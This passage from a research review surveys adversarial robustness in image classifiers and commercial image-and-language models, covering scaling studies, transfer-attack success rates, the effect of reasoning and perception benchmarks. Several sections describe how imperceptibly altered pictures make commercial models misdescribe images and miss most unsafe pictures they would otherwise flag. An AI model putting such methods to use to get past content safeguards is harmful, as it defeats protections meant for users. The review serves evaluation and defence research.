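Robust models are also still less accurate on ordinary images. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and on ImageNet the difference is 13.1 points. Some of this gap arises because robust models often use older network designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss across all the robust models is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

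### Compute without much data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion a few months before Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, varying the size of the network, the training method, the length of training and the strength of the attacks used in training. They then divided the models into groups by training compute, took the most robust model in each group, and fitted a curve through these:

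$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only about 1.02, so a model at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula implies that ten times as much compute would add about 2.4 percentage points to their best model's accuracy, and a further tenfold increase would add about 1.8.

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gains much less from compute than ordinary training does, but they trained no ordinary models themselves and rely on earlier work for the comparison. They also used at most a million generated pictures, while Bartoldson and colleagues used hundreds of millions for their best model. When Debenedetti and colleagues used the generated pictures, robustness rose faster with compute and model size mattered more. The very small exponent may therefore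 mostly describe what happens when developers add compute without enough data. That would fit Schmidt and colleagues' theoretical result that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

Their attempt to reproduce an earlier result also gives reason to be cautious about small differences. They copied the published set-up of a model with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, but reached only 59.92%. That gap of more than 3.6 points is larger than the gain their curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. They could train each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

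### A billion photographs

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and most of the extra training data came from generative models. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues applied adversarial training to full-sized photographs, using models with up to a billion parameters and datasets of more than a billion pictures. They reduced the compute needed by training first on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then briefly on larger ones with stronger attacks.

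Their experiments partly separate the effects of model size, data and training length. The three networks in the table are vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Pictures added to ImageNet's 1.3 million | Compute (first row = 1) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
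|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | none | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | none | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million, longer training | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million, longer still | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion, longest training | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

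A larger model improved robustness more when data and training time also increased. Replacing the Large network with the Huge one added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy when training on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with the larger dataset and longer training. More varied data also helped without longer training, as the Large network gained 1.4 points from the extra 13 million pictures. Ordinary accuracy rose along with robust accuracy throughout, so there was no trade-off between them at this scale.

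The largest model, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the previous best. It was also more robust to attacks that use a different measure of the size of a change, although it had not been trained on them. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation.

Going from the first row of the table to the last adds nearly 16 points for 77 times the compute, or about 8 points for each factor of ten. That is several times the gain in the CIFAR-10 studies. Possible reasons are that the budget is half as large, the added pictures are real photographs, and the starting point left more room for improvement. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

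These results weaken the case for a general plateau near 90%, because Bartoldson and colleagues' formula describes only one dataset, one budget and one family of networks. But eight training runs that change several things at once are too few to show where robust accuracy on ImageNet would level off. The best model still failed on 29% of attacked photographs, and Wang and colleagues did not test how many of those a person could still recognise.

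### Ordinary models and unoptimised changes

Most deployed models have had no adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways:

- random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness;
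- semi-transparent geometric overlays, in two versions that count as separate kinds;
- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds;
- noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage;
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects.

These are black-box changes, and most are plainly visible. Nobody computed them to fool a particular model. The attack success rate here is the share of pictures that a model first read correctly and then got wrong after the change, averaged over the six kinds. For the artistic versions, which have no matching originals, the team estimated it from the difference in accuracy. Across the 36 models they fitted this line:

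$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of images})$$

The line gives 36% at 1.2 million images (a logarithm of about 6.08) and 23% at 22 billion images (about 10.34). This is a drop of about 13 points over a more than 18,000-fold increase in data.

Even that drop may not be due to the data, because developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets. Model size and dataset size had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 12.53. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the success rate by only about 2 points.

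The second fit may underestimate the effect of data. When two quantities rise together, a regression can divide their effects wrongly, and the 36 models also differ in design and training method. Two CLIP models of the same size, with training data selected in a similar way, allow a closer comparison. The average success rate was 27.1% for the model trained on 400 million images and 24.3% for the one trained on 2.5 billion. That is a drop of about 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in data, close to the slope of the first line. Two models are limited evidence, but they suggest that the true effect of data is larger than 0.46.

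The choice of data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. DINOv2-G, which trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. The best SigLIP models almost matched it but trained on about 155 times as many images. Smaller DINOv2 models trained on the same images did worse, so part of DINOv2-G's lead comes from its size.

Filtering training data can also create new weaknesses. One CLIP model trained on 2 billion filtered images handled light overlays better than the model trained on 400 million images, but did worse under the heaviest ones. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that this happened because the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects. A shift like this would not show up in an average over six kinds of change.

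Six people also took a simplified test with ten categories, and were right more than 93% of the time even under heavy overlays. The best models in that test were right about 87% of the time at the heaviest level. One of them was ResNet-50, a small, older network whose accuracy at that level rose from 26% to 87% after the researchers retrained it on pictures with similar overlays. This was about the same as the accuracy of a much more modern DINOv2 model. The retrained network coped with new shapes and sizes of overlay, but not with colours it had not seen in training.

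### Typical changes and worst cases

Zimmerli and colleagues tested typical changes rather than worst cases. Robustness to the two can follow different trends, so these results don't show that ordinary models become harder to attack as they grow.

Suppose an older model misclassifies a certain picture after one in every thousand of the changes an attacker is allowed to make, and a newer model after one in every million. Random changes will cause failures a thousand times less often in the newer model. But an attacker who knows the models' internals can use them to guide the search, and may find a successful change almost as quickly for the newer model as for the older one. If so, both models have zero robust accuracy on that picture.

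Robustness also depends on how familiar a type of image is. As training sets grew, the success rate fell steeply for artistic pictures but much less for noise, blur and weather effects. A likely reason is that collections of billions of web images already contain many paintings and sketches, but few artificially damaged photographs. Training data is much harder to collect for attacks computed separately for each model, because these attacks change whenever the model does.

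Ren and colleagues found the same split when they compared capability with robustness. The Zimmerli study includes no attacks computed for each model but proposes them as a next step. Until someone runs them on the same 36 models, the falling line is evidence only about accidental changes and attackers who cannot adapt to their target.

### When attackers also get more compute

All the image studies above used attacks of fixed strength. Real attackers can also buy more compute, so it matters whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of this, using text models. Its main experiments used language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, adapted for classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks added a short string of text to the input and succeeded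 if they turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, one model was easier to attack than a smaller model from the same family, despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. Using more compute for an attack steadily raised its success rate in every case.

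On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because they use more compute on each example.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender does more adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled the training compute, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own compute. If the attacker's compute had to grow only with the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

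For the same amount of adversarial training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues beyond the models tested, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. This projection also assumes that the attacker uses a method the defender has trained against. Larger models kept more of their protection than smaller ones when the attack text appeared in a slightly different place from the one used in training, but models of every size lost most of their protection when it appeared in a very different place.

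How far this carries over to images is uncertain. An attacker can change an image in very small steps and track how each one affects the model, whereas text can only be changed by swapping whole tokens, which makes the search harder. Attackers may therefore keep up with defenders more easily on images than on text, but nobody has yet measured attack and defence compute together across a comparable range of image models.

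## Attack tests on commercial image-and-language models

Companies keep the internals of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude secret, so outside researchers can rarely run white-box attacks on them. Instead, they use transfer attacks, which they prepare on freely available models. The success rates from these tests are minimums, because an attacker who knew more about the target model could do at least as well. Researchers can learn little from these rates about the effect of any single kind of scale, because a new version of a commercial model usually differs from the old one in size, data and training method.

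### A test of 24 models

The broadest test, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), paired 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen others and altered the first photograph in each pair so that a model would describe it as the second. For example, multiple models described one altered picture of an ostrich as people riding an elephant.

The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across the ten models that the team classed as leading commercial ones. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model.

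The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual budget for image classifiers. The team also tried smaller budgets on six of the ten models:

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Kimi K2.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52% | 40% | 53% | 25% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 64% | 63% | 67% | 67% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 79.7% | 81.4% |

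The results for single models at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests that the team used about 100 pictures for those tests. If so, differences of a few points between models could be due to chance, but the overall drop is far too large to be. Even at 8/255, an attacker with no access to the models' internals got them to give the intended wrong description almost half the time.

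Nie and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible but don't report testing this with people, so some of the altered pictures might mislead a person too, as happened with tiny CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. This is probably rarer with full-sized photographs, which keep more of their original detail.

### What counted as a success

To score each attack, the researchers had the model describe both the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. According to the scoring instructions, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details.

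Some successes may therefore be partial. When the team altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, several models described geese next to a colourful dock, apparently what remained of the toy. Gemini called the picture a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. However, the scoring rarely counts unrelated descriptions as a match. One weak older attack averaged only 0.6% on the same ten models.

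Even when an attack fails, the model may not have read the picture correctly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, looked at what models wrote when three earlier attacks failed. Gemini 2.0 gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 45% to 76% of those cases, and GPT-4o did so in 6% to 21%.

Nie and colleagues also ran two tests that do not depend on similarity scores. In the first, six commercial models answered questions about pictures. Their average accuracy was 60.7% on the originals and 16.1% on the altered versions. In the second, models had to flag unsafe pictures, such as violent ones. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. These results rule out lenient scoring as the only explanation for the main finding.

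The other 14 models in the study, many of them small and freely available, had an average attack success rate of 81.7%, less than five points higher than the commercial group's. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, resisted slightly better than GPT-5.4, at 71.4%. The most resistant of all 24 was ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, at 49.2%. Resistance in this test did not follow general capability. It may partly reflect how closely each model resembles the ones the researchers used to prepare the attack, so Seed's low figure is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack designed for it.

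### An old attack on new models

Li and colleagues published their own attack in March 2025. Nie and colleagues later ran it on newer models from the same companies, again at 16/255:

| Company | Original results (success above 0.3) | Later results (success above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95% | GPT-5.4 29.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 78% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 38.2% |
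| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 42.8% |

The two studies set different thresholds for success, which may explain some of the apparent large gain in the robustness of OpenAI's models. Under the later study's scoring instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means only that two descriptions share a general theme. Li and colleagues would have counted such a case as a success, but Nie and colleagues would not.

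A second measure in the original study gives some idea of how much this matters. Li and colleagues listed keywords for each intended picture and checked how many appeared in the model's description. For GPT-4o, at least one keyword matched in 82% of cases, more than half in 54%, and all in 13%. If "more than half" is a rough stand-in for the stricter threshold, success fell from about 54% on GPT-4o to 29% on GPT-5.4, which is still a large drop but much smaller than the one from 95%. Some of it is probably real, because *On Success and Simplicity*, which used the same measure for both generations, also found that an older attack worked less well on small GPT-5 models than on their GPT-4.1 predecessors.

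Claude showed the opposite trend. The old attack's success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 42.8% on Sonnet 4.6, even though the later study used the stricter threshold. The original study used only 100 pictures, but a rise this large is still unlikely to be chance. So a saved attack method does not always become less effective as models improve.

The next table compares different attacks on the same model, with the same budget and threshold. All the figures come from Nie and colleagues, whose own attack is in the last row.

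| Attack published | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average of ten commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| May 2025 | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| February 2026 | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| March 2026 | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 64.6% |
| September 2026 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 77.1% |

GPT-5.4's measured vulnerability rose by 48 points between the first row and the last, although the model itself did not change. Someone who tested it in the spring of 2026 with the best attack then available would have concluded that it resisted more than half the time and was much more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the newest attack, the two models are less than five points apart, so most of GPT-5.4's apparent advantage came from the limits of the older attacks.

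The newest attack may do somewhat worse on an unfamiliar model, because Nie and colleagues compared versions of it on six of these same commercial models, and the version behind their main results was among the best. They also did not run it on GPT-4o or other closed commercial models from 2024, so the tests cannot show whether vulnerability to the best attack has fallen slightly, stayed level or risen from one generation of these models to the next. The tests do show that vulnerability remains high, and that the falling success of old attacks on GPT models is poor evidence that the weakness is disappearing.

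### Tests on newer models

A month later, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7% on five newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The March 2026 attack from the table above averaged 45.2% on the same five.

The new attack's advantage varied widely between companies' models. It beat the better of two older attacks by about 30 percentage points on each of the GPT-5.6 models. On GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%. The advantage was only 7.3 points on Claude Opus 5 and 9.9 on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The larger gap on OpenAI's models matches the pattern for GPT-5.4.

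These attacks also work through ordinary chat websites, not only through programming interfaces. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, the researchers uploaded altered pictures to the chat websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three companies' models described a pizza in terms of elephants and a dog in terms of tools. The paper presents these as examples and gives no success rate for them, but whatever processing the websites apply to uploaded pictures did not prevent the errors.

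*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes the February 2026 attack, and a later revision adds tests on GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No public test of this kind appears to cover Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, the strongest models from Anthropic and Google.

### Why errors carry over between models

An image-and-language model usually has two main parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes those numbers together with the user's text. If a small change to a picture of a dog makes the encoder produce numbers typical of an elephant, the language model can write a fluent and detailed description of an elephant without making any mistake of its own.

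Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, conclude that vulnerability "propagates primarily through the visual encoder". They worked with LLaVA, a freely available family of models, and three of their results support this:

- They built models around the encoders that Wang and colleagues had trained adversarially on web-scale data. Under strong attacks, these models' accuracy in answering questions about pictures was on average 11.7 points higher than that of models with earlier robust encoders.
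- When they applied adversarial training to a model with an ordinary encoder, it became worse on both attacked and unaltered pictures. The same training helped a model that already had a robust encoder.
- Randomly transforming each picture before an unprotected model read it raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models.

The last result warrants some caution because the attacker did not know about the transformations and so could not adapt to them. In related work, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* that the robustness of adversarially trained models was mainly in the shallow layers, which process the input first.

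Malik and colleagues mostly tested white-box attacks on individual models. These tests show where the error enters a model, but not why a picture prepared on one model should also mislead another. That would require the models' encoders to share weaknesses. Nie and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared the encoders inside two open image-and-language models with the encoders on which they had prepared their attack. Pictures that one encoder placed close together tended to be close together in another. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that models with similar training data learn similar fragile patterns. The encoders in GPT and Claude are secret, so the explanation remains an inference for those models.

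Transfer also has limits. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), which introduced the May 2025 attack in the table, earlier altered pictures often depended too closely on the model used to prepare them and failed on others, especially commercial ones. Transfer is also much less likely when the attacker wants a specific error. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that read a computer screen and choose where to click. Pictures that made one model click in the wrong place also misled the other in 14% to 55% of cases. When the attacker wanted a specific wrong click, only 1.75% to 8.71% of the attacks also worked on the other model.

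*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) had a similar result with exam questions. The researchers altered the pictures in the questions so that students who used AI to cheat would get a particular wrong answer. Their best version of the attack produced that answer only 8.7% of the time on average across five GPT models. The smallest models (Nano) gave it more often than the larger ones.

The high rates in the 24-model study therefore apply to the fairly loose goal of changing what a picture seems to be about. An attacker who can do this cannot necessarily control a model's exact answer or action.

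If most errors arise in the image encoder, a company could make the language model much larger and more capable without reducing the weakness. More inference compute may not help either, since the model may spend the extra time reasoning from the same faulty encoding of the image.

### Longer reasoning

The most hopeful results on inference compute come from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more compute for reasoning while under attack, without adversarially training them against those attacks. In many of the text tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero. Human testers who tried to make o1-preview break its content rules needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. There were exceptions, especially where the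 rules were ambiguous.

For images, the team used o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures. It had to classify pictures from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered in 2023 to mislead Google's chatbot Bard. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. More reasoning improved o1-v's accuracy only modestly. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell from 46% at the lowest reasoning setting to 39% at the highest.

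Even this modest gain may reflect better image classification in general rather than greater robustness, because reasoning also made o1-v more accurate on the unaltered pictures. And because Attack-Bard is a fixed set designed for another company's model, the test could not show how o1-v would perform against an attack designed for it. Zaremba and colleagues name stronger image attacks as a direction for future work.

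McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps most when the model is already somewhat robust. They tested this on Attack-Bard using three versions of LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training and two much larger models without any. The table shows accuracy when the models answered immediately and when they first wrote a description of the picture or brief reasoning.

| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered pictures, without and with reasoning | Altered pictures, without and with reasoning |
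|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% |

The last two models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from only 30, so their scores are not directly comparable with the rest. Still, their size did not protect them. Without reasoning, Qwen lost 44 points of accuracy under attack and Llama lost 36.5, while FARE-LLaVA, a far smaller model with light adversarial training, lost only 5.5.

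The evidence that reasoning helps robust models more is weaker here. On altered pictures, reasoning added 6.5 percentage points for ordinary LLaVA and 9.5 for FARE-LLaVA, a difference of six pictures out of 200. McDonald and colleagues report that only the two adversarially trained models had statistically significant gains, but this does not show that those gains were larger than the other models' gains.

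Their white-box tests provide stronger evidence. The researchers increased inference compute by repeating an instruction about what to do if the picture conflicted with the text, and measured how many steps the attacker needed to succeed. At a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average from about 25 steps to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA. FARE-LLaVA gained little at that budget, but at 16/255 its average rose from about 19 steps to 27. Extra compute therefore helped more when the attack was closer to what the model had been trained on.

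McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern in InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of words of reasoning did little to make it robust until the researchers retrained its vision encoder on attacked pictures. When tested on a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model mentioned it four times, stated that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

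Another example separates seeing from reasoning. Three versions of LLaVA described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried to name the subject from each description alone. Ordinary LLaVA described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. The most robust version described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude named the wrong bird at the low reasoning setting but the right one at the high setting.

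In 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, the attack succeeded about as often on reasoning models as on non-reasoning ones. It succeeded on 94% of pictures with the reasoning model o1 and 95% with GPT-4o. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 35% with extended thinking and 37% without. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models reason only in text and have vision components similar to those of their non-reasoning counterparts.

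Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. More effort did not consistently lower the attacks' success rate on either model. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high effort. In one case, the attack failed when the model answered at once, but after reasoning the model gave the attacker's intended description of the altered picture. The six-point difference may be chance, so the result is better evidence that reasoning fails to protect these models than that it makes them more vulnerable.

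Li and colleagues' explanation would apply less to a model that crops or re-examines a picture while it reasons. Random transformations worked in the tests by Malik and colleagues, which gives some reason to think a second look could help, at least until attackers adapted to it. None of these studies tested that kind of reasoning.

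## Benchmarks and human comparisons: errors with and without an attacker

Models also misread pictures that nobody has altered. If machine vision is becoming more like human vision, these errors should disappear first on pictures that people find easy. Models should also increasingly rely on the same cues as people, and the changes to pictures that still mislead models should increasingly mislead people too. Progress on easy pictures has been very fast, but the evidence on cues and shared errors is more mixed.

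### Circles, lines and letters

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on seven tasks inspired by an optometrist's eye test. For example, the models had to count how many times two lines crossed or name the circled letter in a word. The table shows accuracy for three of the models on some of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Guessing |
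|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 42% | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| Tell whether two circles touch or overlap | 76% | 94% | 91% | 50% |
| Name the circled letter | 74% | 83% | 88% | 6% |
| Count overlapping circles | 41% | 20% | 66% | 20% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 24% | 78% | 20% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 50% | 58% | 78% | 24% |

The average across all four models was 58%. The researchers expected people to get 100%, which is plausible for most of the tasks.

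Most models improved, some to nearly 100%, when the researchers moved the shapes or letters further apart. General ability predicted the results poorly. GPT-4o did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on these simple drawings, though it beat Gemini on seven vision benchmarks that are more complex. Two reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

To find where the errors arose, the researchers also trained a very simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in each of two small, freely available models. The classifier solved the line-crossing and two-circle tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoder's output therefore contained the information needed to answer, but the language model failed to use it.

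Attacks, by contrast, seem to mislead mainly the encoder, as Malik and colleagues found. If the same division holds in large commercial models, developers could remove most ordinary errors by training the language model to use the encoder's output better, but attacks on the encoder would work as well as before.

### Six months of progress

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a harder test released in January 2026, has 388 questions of 22 types, based on textbooks and visual tests for children under 12. The tasks include tracing a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and counting stacked blocks. Two experts had to agree that each answer depended largely on the picture and not on knowledge of language. Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. In a pilot study, it was about 20% behind six-year-olds.

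By July, the gap had almost closed. The January scores for OpenAI and Anthropic come from The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, and the July scores come from *Kimi K3* (2026), a model announcement by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

| | January 2026 | July 2026, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Best model tested | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% | Claude Fable 5, 90.5% |
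| OpenAI's best | GPT-5.2, 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.9% |
| Anthropic's Opus series | Opus 4.5, 14.2% | Opus 4.8, 81.2% |

The gap between the best model and adults fell from 44 points to less than 4. Some of that gain may not reflect better vision, because the July models could write and run Python, for instance to enlarge part of a picture or measure it. Moonshot AI does not report BabyVision scores without Python, but it does for *ZeroBench*, where Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples in the same way as the test questions to study how much such training helps.

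Scores on *ZeroBench* have risen more slowly. It consists of 100 difficult visual puzzles selected so that every leading model at the time would fail, so the starting score of 0% was by design. A year later, the best scores were 19% for answering correctly in at least one of five attempts and 6% for answering correctly in all five. The stricter figure is more relevant to anyone who depends on a model's vision, because a car, for example, cannot choose the best of five readings without knowing which one is correct. A score of 100% may be impossible because some questions probably still contain errors, according to ZeroBench's website.

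### What a high score leaves out

A model that has overcome a weakness on one task may still show it on a similar one. GPT-4o, for example, counted overlapping circles correctly 41% of the time but did no better than guessing on overlapping pentagons (see the first table). In BabyVision's first results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on a task that involved tracing lines through intersections but only 13.2% on one that involved connecting lines, where people scored 89.5%. Each of the 22 task types has only about 18 questions on average, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 70 points.

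Newer models show similar unevenness. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 85.7% on BabyVision with Python. On a counting test in *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*, published by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, Kimi K3 scored 46.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6%. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of elementary perception, none of the five models the company compared reached 60%. Claude Fable 5, which was within 4 points of adults on BabyVision, scored 57.2%. These tests differ in difficulty and in the tools they allow, so the drop from one to another does not measure how much a model's vision depends on familiar puzzles. Still, a near-human score on BabyVision does not establish near-human perception in general.

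The most recent results are higher but still uneven. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra* gives averages of 74.7% and 83.4% for those two models over five vision tasks. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* tested models on questions about scientific images, running each of the 161 tasks three times. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 64% of the tasks. Some of the failures may come from gaps in scientific reasoning rather than from misreading the image. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%.

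Average scores can also hide serious errors. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims to address the gap between saturated benchmark scores and brittleness in real use. It breaks a picture down into separate facts and marks some that a description must get right. A model that describes a street scene fluently but gets one of those facts wrong cannot earn nearly full marks by getting the rest right.

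A benchmark tests only for the errors that somebody thought to include. Once a failure is public, developers can train on examples of it, and the score will rise whether or not related failures remain. Attackers are not limited to the errors in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2% on BabyVision and GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, yet both missed more than 90% of the unsafe pictures that Nie and colleagues had altered. The two studies may have used different reasoning and tool settings, but a gap this large leaves little doubt that a model can be good at elementary vision and still be very easy to attack.

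### Shape, texture and background

A model can also classify images correctly using different cues from those people use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50. It was 43% for AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, so better classification had not brought more human-like vision.

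Training could change this. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on pictures whose textures they had replaced with the styles of paintings, its shape share rose to 81%. Scale seemed to help too. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% for its largest model, the highest figure recorded at the time. But that model also had a different design from ResNet-50 and far more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

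Image-and-language models were less consistent. *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that they usually relied on shape more than their vision encoders did alone. Changing only the wording of the question could move the shape share between 49% and 72%. People can also describe the texture of the cat with elephant skin if asked, so some steering is to be expected, but none of the tested models came near the human shape share.

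The test measures which of two plainly visible cues a model relies on more. It involves no attacker, and reliance on shape is not evidence that the model will withstand small changes computed to cause errors.

Backgrounds can mislead a model much as textures can. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 freely available models that match pictures to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It used ordinary ImageNet photographs and two tests with misleading cues. In the first test, models had to tell whether a celebrity's hair was blonde, a trait linked to gender in the data. In the second, models had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures. Each car appeared against a city or country background and next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, giving eight combinations.

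On both tests, a model's score was its accuracy on its worst group of pictures, such as country cars on a city street beside a traffic light. A model that relied only on the car would be about equally accurate on every group.

| | ImageNet | Hair colour, worst group | Car type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
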